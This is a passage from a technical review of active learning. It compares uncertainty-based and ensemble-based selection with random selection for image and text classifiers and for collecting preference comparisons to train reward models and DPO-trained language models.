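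Predictive entropy was the best active method overall, but it probably required the most work from annotators. Most studies measure labelling effort by counting voxels, although a block of pure background takes seconds to label and a block with several organs can take a long time. In the nnActive study, Lüth and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure of how quickly a method approaches the performance of a network trained on all the data as the number of labelled foreground voxels grows. A method that performs best per voxel can do worse on this measure if its advantage comes from choosing the blocks that are hardest to label.

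The active methods improved with smaller batches and longer training, so the comparison isn't final. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), which builds on the same software, presents a simple method as the way to beat random selection.

Whether a stronger random baseline exists depends on the data. In a kidney scan, an annotator knows roughly where to look. In the Bosch study of eye scans, recognizing a diseased eye is the labelling task itself, so nobody could easily have picked out the diseased eyes beforehand. For the Quora pairs, looking at questions on similar topics was an easy way to find examples, but it produced bad training data because it left out the easy cases. A user with rare classes should first ask whether someone can easily find examples of them without missing whole kinds.

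### What pretrained features change

Most of the studies so far trained networks from random weights, but users today more often start with a network pretrained on a very large collection of images or text. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty sampling than with random selection. Without pretraining, the same models did no better with uncertainty sampling than with random selection, or did worse.

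One explanation for why active selection works better with pretrained models is that they can recognise ambiguous examples. Suppose a classifier has seen only red squares and blue circles, with different labels. The data don't show whether colour or shape determines the label, so the correct label for a blue square is undefined. A pretrained model already represents colour and shape as separate properties. These suggest different labels for a blue square, so the model's prediction is uncertain and the algorithm requests the label, which resolves the ambiguity. A network trained from scratch may have learned only about colour, in which case it will confidently label the blue square by colour, even if shape is what matters, and the algorithm will never request its label.

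Tamkin and colleagues found that such properties, including rare product categories and unusual backgrounds, were much easier to separate in the representations of pretrained models. However, "up to five times" is the best case, and in their tasks a few informative examples could resolve an ambiguity. *Plex (2022)*, which tested large pretrained models on four image datasets, also reports that margin sampling almost always beat random selection when the models were pretrained.

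Lüth and colleagues conclude from their five-dataset study that gains over random selection were generally smaller after pretraining. This seems to conflict with the findings above, but much of the conflict disappears when their results are split by budget. At the largest budget, pretraining reduced BADGE's gain on four of the five datasets, for example from 5.5 to 2.0 points on the traffic images. At the smallest budget, it increased the gain on four of the five. On the skin images, BADGE was 1.7 points worse than random selection with standard training and 0.7 points better after pretraining.

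This pattern makes sense if pretraining both makes early predictions more meaningful, which lessens the cold start problem, and raises the accuracy of random selection, which leaves less to gain later. The evidence for the first effect is weak, though, because the differences at the smallest budget are about as large as the variation between runs. The pretraining also differed, because Lüth and colleagues pretrained on the unlabelled pool itself, not on a large outside collection.

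With pretraining, active learning also needs much less computation. A user can run every example through a large network once, store the resulting list of numbers (its embedding), and train only a small classifier on the embeddings in each round. Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) did this for ten text classification tasks in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*. They compared embeddings from five large language models with those from two smaller ones, and ran each experiment five times, with 20 rounds of selection each time.

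No selection rule was best everywhere. Margin sampling did very well on some datasets, while BADGE and entropy were more consistent across tasks and often did better with higher-quality embeddings. For choosing the starting set, TypiClust was most often the best method up to about 250 to 300 labels, and beyond that random selection was competitive. TypiClust helped most on a task with 77 kinds of banking question, where a small random set is likely to miss some kinds, and made almost no difference on a task with two classes. The core-set method gave worse starting sets than random selection.

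By contrast, the core-set method beat random selection on the development data of a 2026 competition on animal sounds, scoring 0.460 against 0.390. The score was the mean average precision over all species or call types, averaged along the learning curve and over five runs. McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026), in *BioDCASE*, invited teams to submit rules for selecting clips from recordings of birds and whales. All teams used the same embeddings and small classifier, and each rule could choose up to 500 five-second clips per dataset.

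The final ranking used separate test clips from the same four collections. This table shows random selection, the three other baselines and the winning entry.

| Method | Sierra Nevada birds | Hawai'i birds | Pennsylvania birds | Antarctic whales | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.374 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.465 | 0.401 |
| Margin sampling | 0.438 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.408 |
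| TypiClust | 0.430 | 0.358 | 0.421 | 0.477 | 0.421 |
| Core-set method | 0.531 | 0.394 | 0.453 | 0.477 | 0.464 |
| Winning entry | 0.625 | 0.421 | 0.480 | 0.502 | 0.507 |

The winning entry scored 26.4% higher than random selection. Its advantage was 67% on the Sierra Nevada recordings but only 8% on the whale recordings. The Sierra Nevada clips contain the fewest labelled sounds, about one for every two clips. This again suggests that active selection helps most when the interesting examples are sparse, though McEwen and colleagues caution that four datasets are too few to establish this.

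Margin sampling, the pure uncertainty rule, did worse than random selection on three of the four datasets. It also took more annotation work than its label count suggests, because its clips contained about 1,264 labelled sounds on average, compared with 966 for random selection. An annotator would have had to identify nearly a third more sounds for a gain of 0.007. The core-set method, which ignores uncertainty, gained 0.063 with only 6% more sounds.

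The winning entry combined variety and uncertainty. It chose varied clips at first and considered uncertainty only once the classifier had become confident enough, never giving it more weight than variety. This is close to what Hacohen and colleagues recommend for small and large budgets. None of the four baselines used a committee, so the competition offers little evidence on choosing clips by disagreement between models.

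Two of the ten submitted rules finished below random selection, although their designers could test them on development data from the same sites. The organizers cut the recordings into five-second clips before dividing them between training and test data, so clips from one recording can appear in both. The scores therefore measure how well the rules perform on new clips from familiar sites, which is easier than doing so at a new site.

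### The validation paradox

In ordinary machine learning, someone starting a new project can try several methods on the same labelled dataset and keep the best. In active learning, each selection rule picks different examples to label, so trying a rule means paying to label the examples it picks. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox.

A team that can label only 1,000 examples would need nearly 3,000 labels to compare BALD, BADGE and random selection fairly, because each method needs its own 1,000, apart from the shared starting set and any examples that more than one method picks. Once the team has labeled that much data, the answer is no longer useful. The comparison would also include only one run per method, and Werner and colleagues showed that single runs can easily rank methods in the wrong order.

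The user has to rely on results from other datasets, which can be badly misleading. With a pretrained network and the largest budget, BALD beat random selection on all three development datasets, by 1.0, 0.3 and 1.9 points, so a careful researcher could reasonably have recommended it. It then beat random selection by 3.7 points on the skin images but lost by 9.3 points on the traffic images. This is a reason to prefer a rule whose worst losses are small, and Lüth and colleagues recommend BADGE for this reason, even though other rules sometimes gained more.

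*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026), a review of 164 studies, describes another drawback of actively chosen labels. A project needs labels to train a model and to measure how well it works, and actively chosen labels are unsuitable for measurement. Uncertainty sampling collects the hard cases near the boundary between classes, so a model's error rate on them will be higher than on ordinary data. Randomly chosen labels can serve both purposes, because a user can train on four-fifths of them, test on the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth each time.

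A fair count of the labels saved should therefore subtract those used for a separate random test set. In the Bosch study, a test set of 1,000 random images would use up nearly 40% of the 2,600 labels that ensemble selection saved. A review by McEwen and colleagues found that ecology studies almost never count these labels, and that many also omit the comparison with random selection.

For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on natural language processing, between December 2024 and January 2025. Sixty-three had used active learning, and the researchers looked closely at 33 recent projects with human annotators. Uncertainty sampling was the most common selection rule, mostly with small language models such as BERT.

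The users considered 91% of the projects successful and active learning effective in 67%, and 28 of the 33 said they would use it again. But a successful project shows only that the final model was good enough. Users can't know whether random selection would have done as well unless they also label a randomly selected set. The sample also leans towards people who like the method, since Romberg and colleagues personally invited 601 people who had published on active learning.

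Respondents who had never used active learning most often gave a lack of expertise (49%) or the effort of setting it up (37%) as a reason for not using it. Only 14% doubted that it works. More than half of the users would accept waiting a full day for a model to retrain between rounds. That is enough time to train five moderately sized networks, so the computation an ensemble needs is manageable for many projects. The benefit is harder to judge. Romberg and colleagues list the inability to estimate savings in advance among the main obstacles, as did a 2009 survey of the same field.

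## Do ensembles of reward models pick better questions than random selection?

Chatbot developers rely heavily on preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Collecting them is slow. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons of written summaries, at five minutes each, would take about four years of full-time work. Several groups have therefore tried using an ensemble of reward models to choose which comparisons people should make.

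### From comparisons to a committee

A reward model is a network that gives each answer a number, its reward. It learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. An answer with a reward of 2 beats one with a reward of 1 with probability 73%, and the probability is the same for rewards of 7 and 6. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices people made. We can then train a language model to produce answers that earn high rewards.

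A committee is either several reward models or one large model with several small output networks, called heads. Suppose a committee of three gives these rewards to four answers to the same request.

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| D | −6 | −3 | −6 |

The maximum-variance rule picks the pair for which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities vary most. The three members put C's chance of beating D at 95%, 5% and 95%, a variance of 0.18, and A's chance of beating B at 62%, 88% and 27%, a variance of 0.06. The rule therefore picks C and D for a person to compare, although every member rates both far below A and B.

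Thompson sampling picks one member of the ensemble at random and treats its scores as correct. Double Thompson sampling does this twice to get a pair of answers. If it draws members 1 and 3, which score A and B highest, a person compares A and B. This method uses labels mostly on answers that could plausibly be the best, and would rarely provide information about C and D.

### Robots and Atari games

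Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them a score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. An ensemble of three reward models learned from those choices, and the agents learned to earn high predicted rewards. For each batch of questions, the algorithm drew ten times as many clip pairs as people would see and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

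To test this rule, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with clip pairs drawn at random. Both versions averaged the reward predictions of a committee of three, so they differed only in how pairs were selected. In these tests, a program used the true score to label 700 pairs for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

The results were mixed. Christiano and colleagues write that their selection rule made performance worse in some tasks, and they call it a crude approximation to choosing the question with the most valuable answer. Gleave and Irving read the same results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks, which would be about 11 of the 15 (eight robot tasks and seven Atari games). A rule with no effect would beat random selection on 11 or more tasks about 6% of the time, so the overall advantage is plausible but not well established. The results for individual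 tasks are even weaker evidence, since each robot result averages five runs and each Atari result only three.

The possible savings were also small. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Even if selection had halved the number of labels, it would have saved about $18, less than the computing cost.

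A year later, a group that included three of the same researchers dropped the method. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games and drew their clips uniformly at random. They would ideally have selected clips by uncertainty, but they report that the ensemble's estimates did not improve on random selection and slowed the reward model's updates. They give no figures, and their agents used a different learning algorithm and started from human demonstrations, so this is more a report of practical experience than a controlled test. It still counts against the method, because these researchers knew it well and had good reason to keep it if it worked.

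In the thesis *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tests seven possible explanations for the mixed results, including oversized batches, poor uncertainty estimates and a reward model that is never retrained from scratch. Clarke concludes that the outcome depends on how many comparisons the reward model needs to learn the task and how often the agent produces informative behaviour. Selection can't help if a few dozen random comparisons are enough, or if the agent almost never does anything informative. Both properties vary between games, so the same method could beat random selection in one game and lose to it in another.

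### Four thousand summaries

Language models posed a new problem because their reward models start from a network already trained on a large amount of text. Gleave and Irving started each ensemble member from a copy of the same pretrained model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one, and trained the whole network on the comparisons. To make the members differ more, they also ignored a random half of the comparisons for each member and counted the other half double.

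The training pool held 92,858 comparisons from an earlier project, in which people had compared pairs of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. The algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random, revealed the human label of the one it scored as most informative, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. The reward model had 417 million parameters, and each method ran with five random seeds.

Gleave and Irving compared random selection with three rules. Uncertainty sampling picked the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50-50. The variance rule picked the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, much as in the Atari study. Their version of Thompson sampling drew one member at random and picked the comparison that member gave the highest reward. None of the three rules produced a significantly more accurate model than random selection did, either on held-out Reddit summaries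 or on summaries of news articles, which the model had not trained on. The same was true with 1,024 labels.

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because people often disagree about which of two summaries is better, and how much they disagree varies widely from pair to pair. Many predictions near 50-50 would then reflect aleatoric uncertainty. The variance rule was meant to avoid pairs like these, so its failure is more surprising.

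The experiment could have missed a small gain. The 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels on only 61.8% of the test pairs (±3 points across five seeds) even when trained on all 92,858 comparisons, while guessing would get 50%. Training on 4,096 randomly selected labels already captures part of that 12-point difference, so better selection could have added at most a few points, and a one-point gain would have been hard to detect.

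### How well did disagreement track error?

Gleave and Irving then checked the committee's uncertainty directly. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human comparisons, and used its predictions to generate artificial labels for a new committee. If the oracle gave the first summary a 70% chance of winning, the labels favored it 70% of the time on average. They therefore knew the true probability for every pair, so any gap between it and the committee's prediction was the committee's error.

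They ranked the pairs by this error and by the variance among the members, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest for any committee. At 0.36, disagreement among the members accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. This weak correlation also matters for systems that send risky cases to a person when a committee disagrees.

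By contrast, the committee's average predictions were well calibrated. A committee can therefore accurately predict its overall error rate and still be poor at identifying which cases it has yet to learn.

A correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error should still help find pairs with larger errors. If the two followed a normal distribution, the largest error among 16 pairs would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The pair with the most disagreement would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above the average, roughly a third of what a perfect measure would achieve. Poor uncertainty estimates can therefore explain why the gain was too small to detect, but they shouldn't have eliminated it unless pairs with large errors aren't necessarily useful to label.

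### What else could explain the null result?

The problem might be the rule for choosing questions based on uncertainty. Gleave and Irving doubt this because the variance rule had worked for Christiano and colleagues. But it had worked only on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues had seen no benefit from it, which weakens the argument.

The comparisons might also have been about equally informative. All of them concerned summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and if any sample improves the model about as much as any other, no rule can beat random selection by much. Searching for the comparisons that most improve accuracy on held-out data would help check this, because it gives a rough upper limit on what selection could achieve. Lu and colleagues ran a similar search on small tabular datasets and found a large gap between its results and those of the best real strategy. Gleave and Irving proposed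 such a test but did not run it.

Gleave and Irving's preferred explanation is that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Starting from that model lets a reward model learn from a few thousand comparisons, but it may also leave the members with the same blind spots. The image experiments of Beluch and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since their ensemble did worse when its members shared starting weights. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several separate language models, which would multiply the most expensive step. Their explanation remains a conjecture because they did not compare ensembles built from one pretrained model with ensembles built from several.

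A larger ensemble might help instead. The correlation rose by about 0.03 each time the ensemble doubled in size. If it kept rising at that rate, an ensemble of 1,000 would reach about 0.5. Gleave and Irving think thousands of members might be enough, and suggest ways to imitate an ensemble that large with less compute, such as training only a small part of each network.

### Composing the question

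Two years later, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) reported a large gain from a committee that shared even more of its network. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, they kept a small pretrained model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a small reward network on top of it. This was an epistemic neural network, which takes a random number as an extra input. Each value of that number gives a different reward function, so each value acts like a committee member. Training also pulls the network back towards its random starting weights, which keeps the reward functions different where the data do not determine the reward.

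The algorithm received requests at random, generated 100 answers to each with Gemini Nano, and chose two of them to compare, rather than choosing among existing comparisons. That gave it 4,950 possible pairs per request, while Gleave and Irving's algorithm had 16 comparisons to choose from. The random baseline took two answers straight from the language model, as most developers do.

Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than the random baseline to reach high performance. It also beat the best rule that Dwaracherla and colleagues could find without uncertainty estimates, which favoured answers with high predicted rewards. This comparison separates the benefit of using uncertainty estimates from the benefit of favouring answers that look good. Double Thompson sampling also beat the maximum-variance rule, which they call infomax. They think infomax wastes comparisons on answers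 that earlier labels had already ruled out, like C and D in the example above.

The labels came from a simulated rater instead of people. The rater was a larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, and it chose each winner at random according to its predicted probabilities. In the final test, the same rater compared an answer from Gemini Nano with the answer that the trained reward model scored highest out of many. Performance was the rate at which the rater preferred the reward model's choice. This measure depends mostly on finding the best answer and hardly at all on ranking the bad ones correctly, which suits double Thompson sampling very well.

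### A tenfold gain, and what it includes

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by updating the language model itself as the comparisons came in. The language model was Gemma, an open model with nine billion parameters, and an ensemble of reward heads estimated uncertainty. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human raters. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched a standard method trained on 200,000.

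The new algorithm differs from the standard method in several ways besides how it selects questions. The standard method collects all its comparisons from the original language model, then trains the reward model and then the language model. The new algorithm updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so people (or the simulator) always judge answers from the latest version. It also adds a small positive number to every training signal, which stops the language model from suddenly getting worse, a problem that had limited earlier methods of this kind.

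Updating during data collection can help a great deal even without an ensemble. Christiano and colleagues had already found that their agents did badly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. On Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version of their algorithm that updates continuously but picks two of 16 answers at random. The gap between that version and the full algorithm is a fair measure of what selection adds, unlike the tenfold figure, which compares the full algorithm with the standard method.

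They also project that one million comparisons would match a billion under the standard method, a 1,000-fold gain. This extrapolates far beyond their data, which had 200,000 training requests with one comparison each. They say they do not provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

### A clear gap beats a close call

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compare the rules most directly, in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each of about 60,000 requests, they collected answers from 30 open language models, from very small to very large, and let a rule pick two of the answers. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of small reward heads on a fixed pretrained model, much like the design in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. Qwen 3, a language model with 235 billion parameters, judged the answers in place of people.

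They then used each set of comparisons to train two models. The first was an eight-billion-parameter language model, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They scored it on tests of mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The second was a new reward model, which they scored on RewardBench 2, a standard test for such models. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting model. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

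| Rule | Pair it picks | Answers judged per request | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | the pair with the least certain winner | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two plausible best answers | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | a plausible best and a plausible worst | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
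| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | the best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | a large and a small model's answers | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax, the rule closest to plain disagreement, was clearly worse than random selection for the language model and no better than noise for the reward model. Double Thompson sampling, which won in the DeepMind study, lost to random selection for both models. The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues designed, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, won by a wide margin. Both look for pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. In the earlier example, they would compare A or B with C or D.

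The Bradley-Terry model helps explain why InfoMax does badly. Suppose the committee rates two answers as equally good, give or take one unit of reward. The first answer's chance of winning then lies between 27% and 73%, a range of 46 points. If the committee rates the first answer three units better, with the same uncertainty, the chance lies between 88% and 98%, a range of 10 points. InfoMax picks the pair with the wider range, so it favors evenly matched answers, while DeltaUCB picks the pair with the higher upper limit, so it favors pairs with a clear winner. Melikidze and colleagues argue that clear wins give DPO a cleaner signal than pairs of similar answers.

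The paper's abstract reports comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. These results are for the language model. Training it with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the two new rules gave better results than training it on 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the results of training on the full original dataset, a reduction of a third.

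The claim also holds only against some of the simple baselines. DeltaQwen pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes the large model's answer is better, so it needs no judging. With DPO, it did slightly better than the new rules. But it produced a poor reward model, and its advantage disappeared with two other training methods. Random selection did much better with those methods than with DPO, but only with large datasets.

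It isn't clear how much the committee's uncertainty contributed to the gains. MaxMin ignores uncertainty and uses only the judge's scores for all 30 answers, yet it performs almost as well as the new rules. This suggests that the committee mostly predicts which answers the judge would rate highest and lowest, with a fifteenth of the judging. None of the nine rules in the study simply pairs the answers with the highest and lowest average predicted reward. Without such a rule to compare against, the gains are evidence for choosing pairs with a large gap in quality, which a single reward model might do just as well.

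### Which differences matter?

These studies disagree about whether a committee helps, but they also gave it different jobs. The next table sets out the differences.

| Study | What the members share | Choice for each question | Labels in the comparison with random selection | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | nothing but the task | clip pairs, ten for each one kept | program that reads the true score | agent's true score |
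| Gleave and Irving | starting weights of one pretrained model | 16 existing comparisons | people | accuracy on held-out comparisons |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | a fixed pretrained model | 100 new answers to one request | simulated rater | quality of the best answer found |
| Asghari and colleagues | one pretrained model | new answers from the latest model | simulated rater | quality of the trained model's answers |
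| Melikidze and colleagues | a fixed pretrained model | answers from 30 models to one request | language model as judge | separate benchmarks |

A shared pretrained model can't be the whole explanation for the null result on summaries. The committee in the 2024 DeepMind study shared its entire language model and still produced useful uncertainty estimates, while Gleave and Irving's members could change every layer. How the unshared parts are kept different from each other may matter more. Both the 2024 study and *ActiveUltraFeedback* pull each head back towards its own random starting point, and Gleave and Irving did not. None of these studies tested the two designs on the same data.

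The range of choices probably matters as well. An algorithm that can only pick one of 16 ready-made comparisons may find nothing unusual among them, whereas one that composes its own pairs can create comparisons that would almost never turn up at random, such as an excellent answer against a terrible one. Gleave and Irving warned that their design might underestimate active learning for this reason. This difference also makes the positive results weak evidence about the classic use of active learning, which is choosing which items from a fixed pool to label. The 2024 study drew its requests at random, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* used every request in its collection.

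The ranking of selection rules can reverse depending on how success is measured. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on the best answers, so it did well at finding the best of many answers from one model. It did badly when the comparisons were used to train a model with DPO, which learns from contrasts, or to build a reward model, which must also recognise mediocre answers. A developer has to know how the comparisons will be used before choosing a rule, and a dataset collected for one purpose may serve another poorly. Random selection is less exposed to this risk. The same concern applies to selection by a language model's own probabilities, which needs no committee.

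The difference between these studies that should worry a practitioner most is whether people or simulated raters supplied the labels. Of the studies that give figures comparing active with random selection, only Gleave and Irving's used human judgements, and it found no gain. Simulated raters don't fully explain the positive results, because the weak correlation between disagreement and error appeared with simulated labels too. But a simulated rater is itself a reward model, so another reward model can learn its preferences more easily than those of a crowd of people. Christiano and colleagues found that on the robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient. They also had to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is. Such mistakes would do the most damage to selection rules that seek out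 pairs with a clear gap in quality, because a wrong answer about an excellent and a terrible response misleads the model far more than a wrong answer about two similar ones.

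## Does selection help when the language model's own uncertainty picks the questions?

All the rules in the previous section need at least one reward model, but many developers no longer train one and use DPO (Rafailov et al., 2023) instead. A DPO-trained model still implicitly defines a reward for every possible answer, so several groups have used the language model itself to choose which pairs of answers to label.

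### A reward without a reward model

Suppose a developer wants a model whose answers earn a high reward $r$ but that stays close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. A number $\beta$ sets how heavily straying from the reference model counts against the reward. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

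$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + Z(x)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The term $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to one request, so it cancels when two of them are compared.

An answer therefore has a high reward if training has made it more likely. For example, let $\beta$ be 0.2, and suppose training has raised answer A's log probability by 10 and lowered B's by 5. The rewards are 2 and −1, and under the Bradley-Terry model, A has a 95% chance of beating B.

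DPO adjusts the model so that these predictions match the labels. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the size of the step is proportional to the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.05 if A wins, so little changes, and 0.95 if B wins.

### Picking pairs by entropy and margin

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built two scores that need no committee. One is the entropy of the model's answers to a request, estimated from eight sampled answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different texts. The other, which they call certainty, is the margin between the rewards of two answers. They keep the pairs with the largest margins, reasoning that a confident prediction that is wrong produces the largest correction.

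They tested each score alone and the two combined. For summarizing Reddit posts, each round of the combined rule worked as follows.

1. Draw 8,192 posts at random and estimate the entropy of each.
2. Keep the 2,048 posts with the highest entropy and generate two summaries of each.
3. Send the 128 pairs with the largest margins to the judge, which was GPT-4.
4. Train the model again from its starting point on all the labels so far.

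Estimating the entropies takes about 65,000 sampled summaries per round, whereas random selection needs only 256.

The models had 774 million and 805 million parameters. The easier task was to finish a film review so that it sounded positive. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text, averaged over nine runs. The comparison text came from the untrained model for reviews and from people for summaries.

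| Task and labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Selecting by entropy alone did about as well as random selection. Selecting by margin gained one to six points, with standard errors mostly around one point or less, so the gain looks real. On reviews, 256 labels chosen by margin worked about as well as roughly 450 random ones, by interpolation. Combining the scores did not consistently help, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

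The margin can't help in the first round because the model and its reference are still identical, so every reward is zero and all pairs tie. With 128 labels, all four methods scored within two points of each other on both tasks.

The reasoning about large corrections is also weaker than it looks, because confident pairs get a larger average weight than uncertain ones only if the model is wrong about them more than half the time. If the model is 95% sure of a pair and is wrong on 30% of such pairs, the average weight of the correction is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, while a pair the model rates 50-50 always has a weight of 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues did find many confident mistakes among the selected pairs. But the gain may come as much from the clearer contrast between the two answers in a large-margin pair, which is the advantage Melikidze and colleagues claim for pairs with a clear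 winner.

### Using gradients to avoid repetition

The margin shows how far apart the model rates two answers, but it doesn't show whether a label for them would teach the model anything new. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, score that directly. For each pair they compute the gradient of each answer's reward with respect to the model's weights, and take the difference $g$ between the two. The score is

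$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

The matrix $V$ records how heavily the chosen pairs have covered each direction. If they have covered one direction a hundred times as heavily as another, a new pair pointing in the well-covered direction scores a tenth as much as an equally long pair pointing in the other. The method updates $V$ after every choice, even within a batch, so near-copies of a chosen pair immediately score lower.

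A language model's full gradient is as large as the model, so Lin and colleagues compute the gradient only for a small set of added weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same length, because long answers tend to have small gradients and the score would otherwise favour short ones. They prove that the score limits the error in the estimated reward gap, but only for very wide, fully connected networks. Part of the proof is missing for transformers, the design behind today's language models.

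The ActiveDPO paper tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and on long answers to questions. In each round, the selection rule chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. A reward model trained on human comparisons labelled the pairs and also scored the final answers to 100 test requests. ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random selection across the models and datasets, although on one test with Llama-2-7B its lead had nearly disappeared by the last round.

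The same experiments tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, where it started well and then faded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing accuracy. Early on, a large margin often means that the model is confidently wrong. Later it mostly means that the model already ranks the pair correctly, so the label teaches it very little.

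Lin and colleagues also trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different texts and then gave each the same three sets of comparisons. The set that was most helpful to one version was least helpful to the other. They take this as a reason to let the model being trained choose its own data. It is equally a reason to doubt that comparisons chosen by one model will suit its successor, a problem Lowell and colleagues raised for classifiers.

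### Margins reversed, on problems with right answers

Mathematics problems provide a different test because each has one correct answer, so the labels have little noise. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) samples eight solutions to each problem and measures how many reach the same final answer. The most common answer becomes the provisional winner and the least common one the loser. In each of four rounds, GPT-5 checked 300 of these pairs with access to the correct answers. Half were the pairs on which the model's solutions agreed least. The other half had high agreement but looked unlike problems the model had already solved, a sign that the model might be consistently wrong. The method also trains on high-agreement pairs that nobody checked and on new problems that the model writes.

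Xu and colleagues used random selection and the rules of Muldrew and colleagues as baselines, but reversed the margin rule, keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps. Their results therefore show how well near-ties work compared with random pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent after four rounds. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MATH of competition problems and WebInstruct of physics problems.

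| Model and test | Before training | Random | Smallest margin | High entropy, then smallest margin | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
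| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct beat random selection by 5.1 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on MATH and 8.1 on WebInstruct, averaged over the two models. The paper's headline gains of 8 to 13 points are over the untrained model.

Much of that comes from the additional training data. When Xu and colleagues removed the unchecked pairs and the new problems from the Llama3-8B runs, leaving only their rule for choosing which pairs GPT-5 checks, accuracy was 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct. Selection alone gained 1.8 points over random selection on GSM8K, nothing on MATH and 3.9 points on WebInstruct. The WebInstruct test has 156 problems, so 3.9 points is about six problems.

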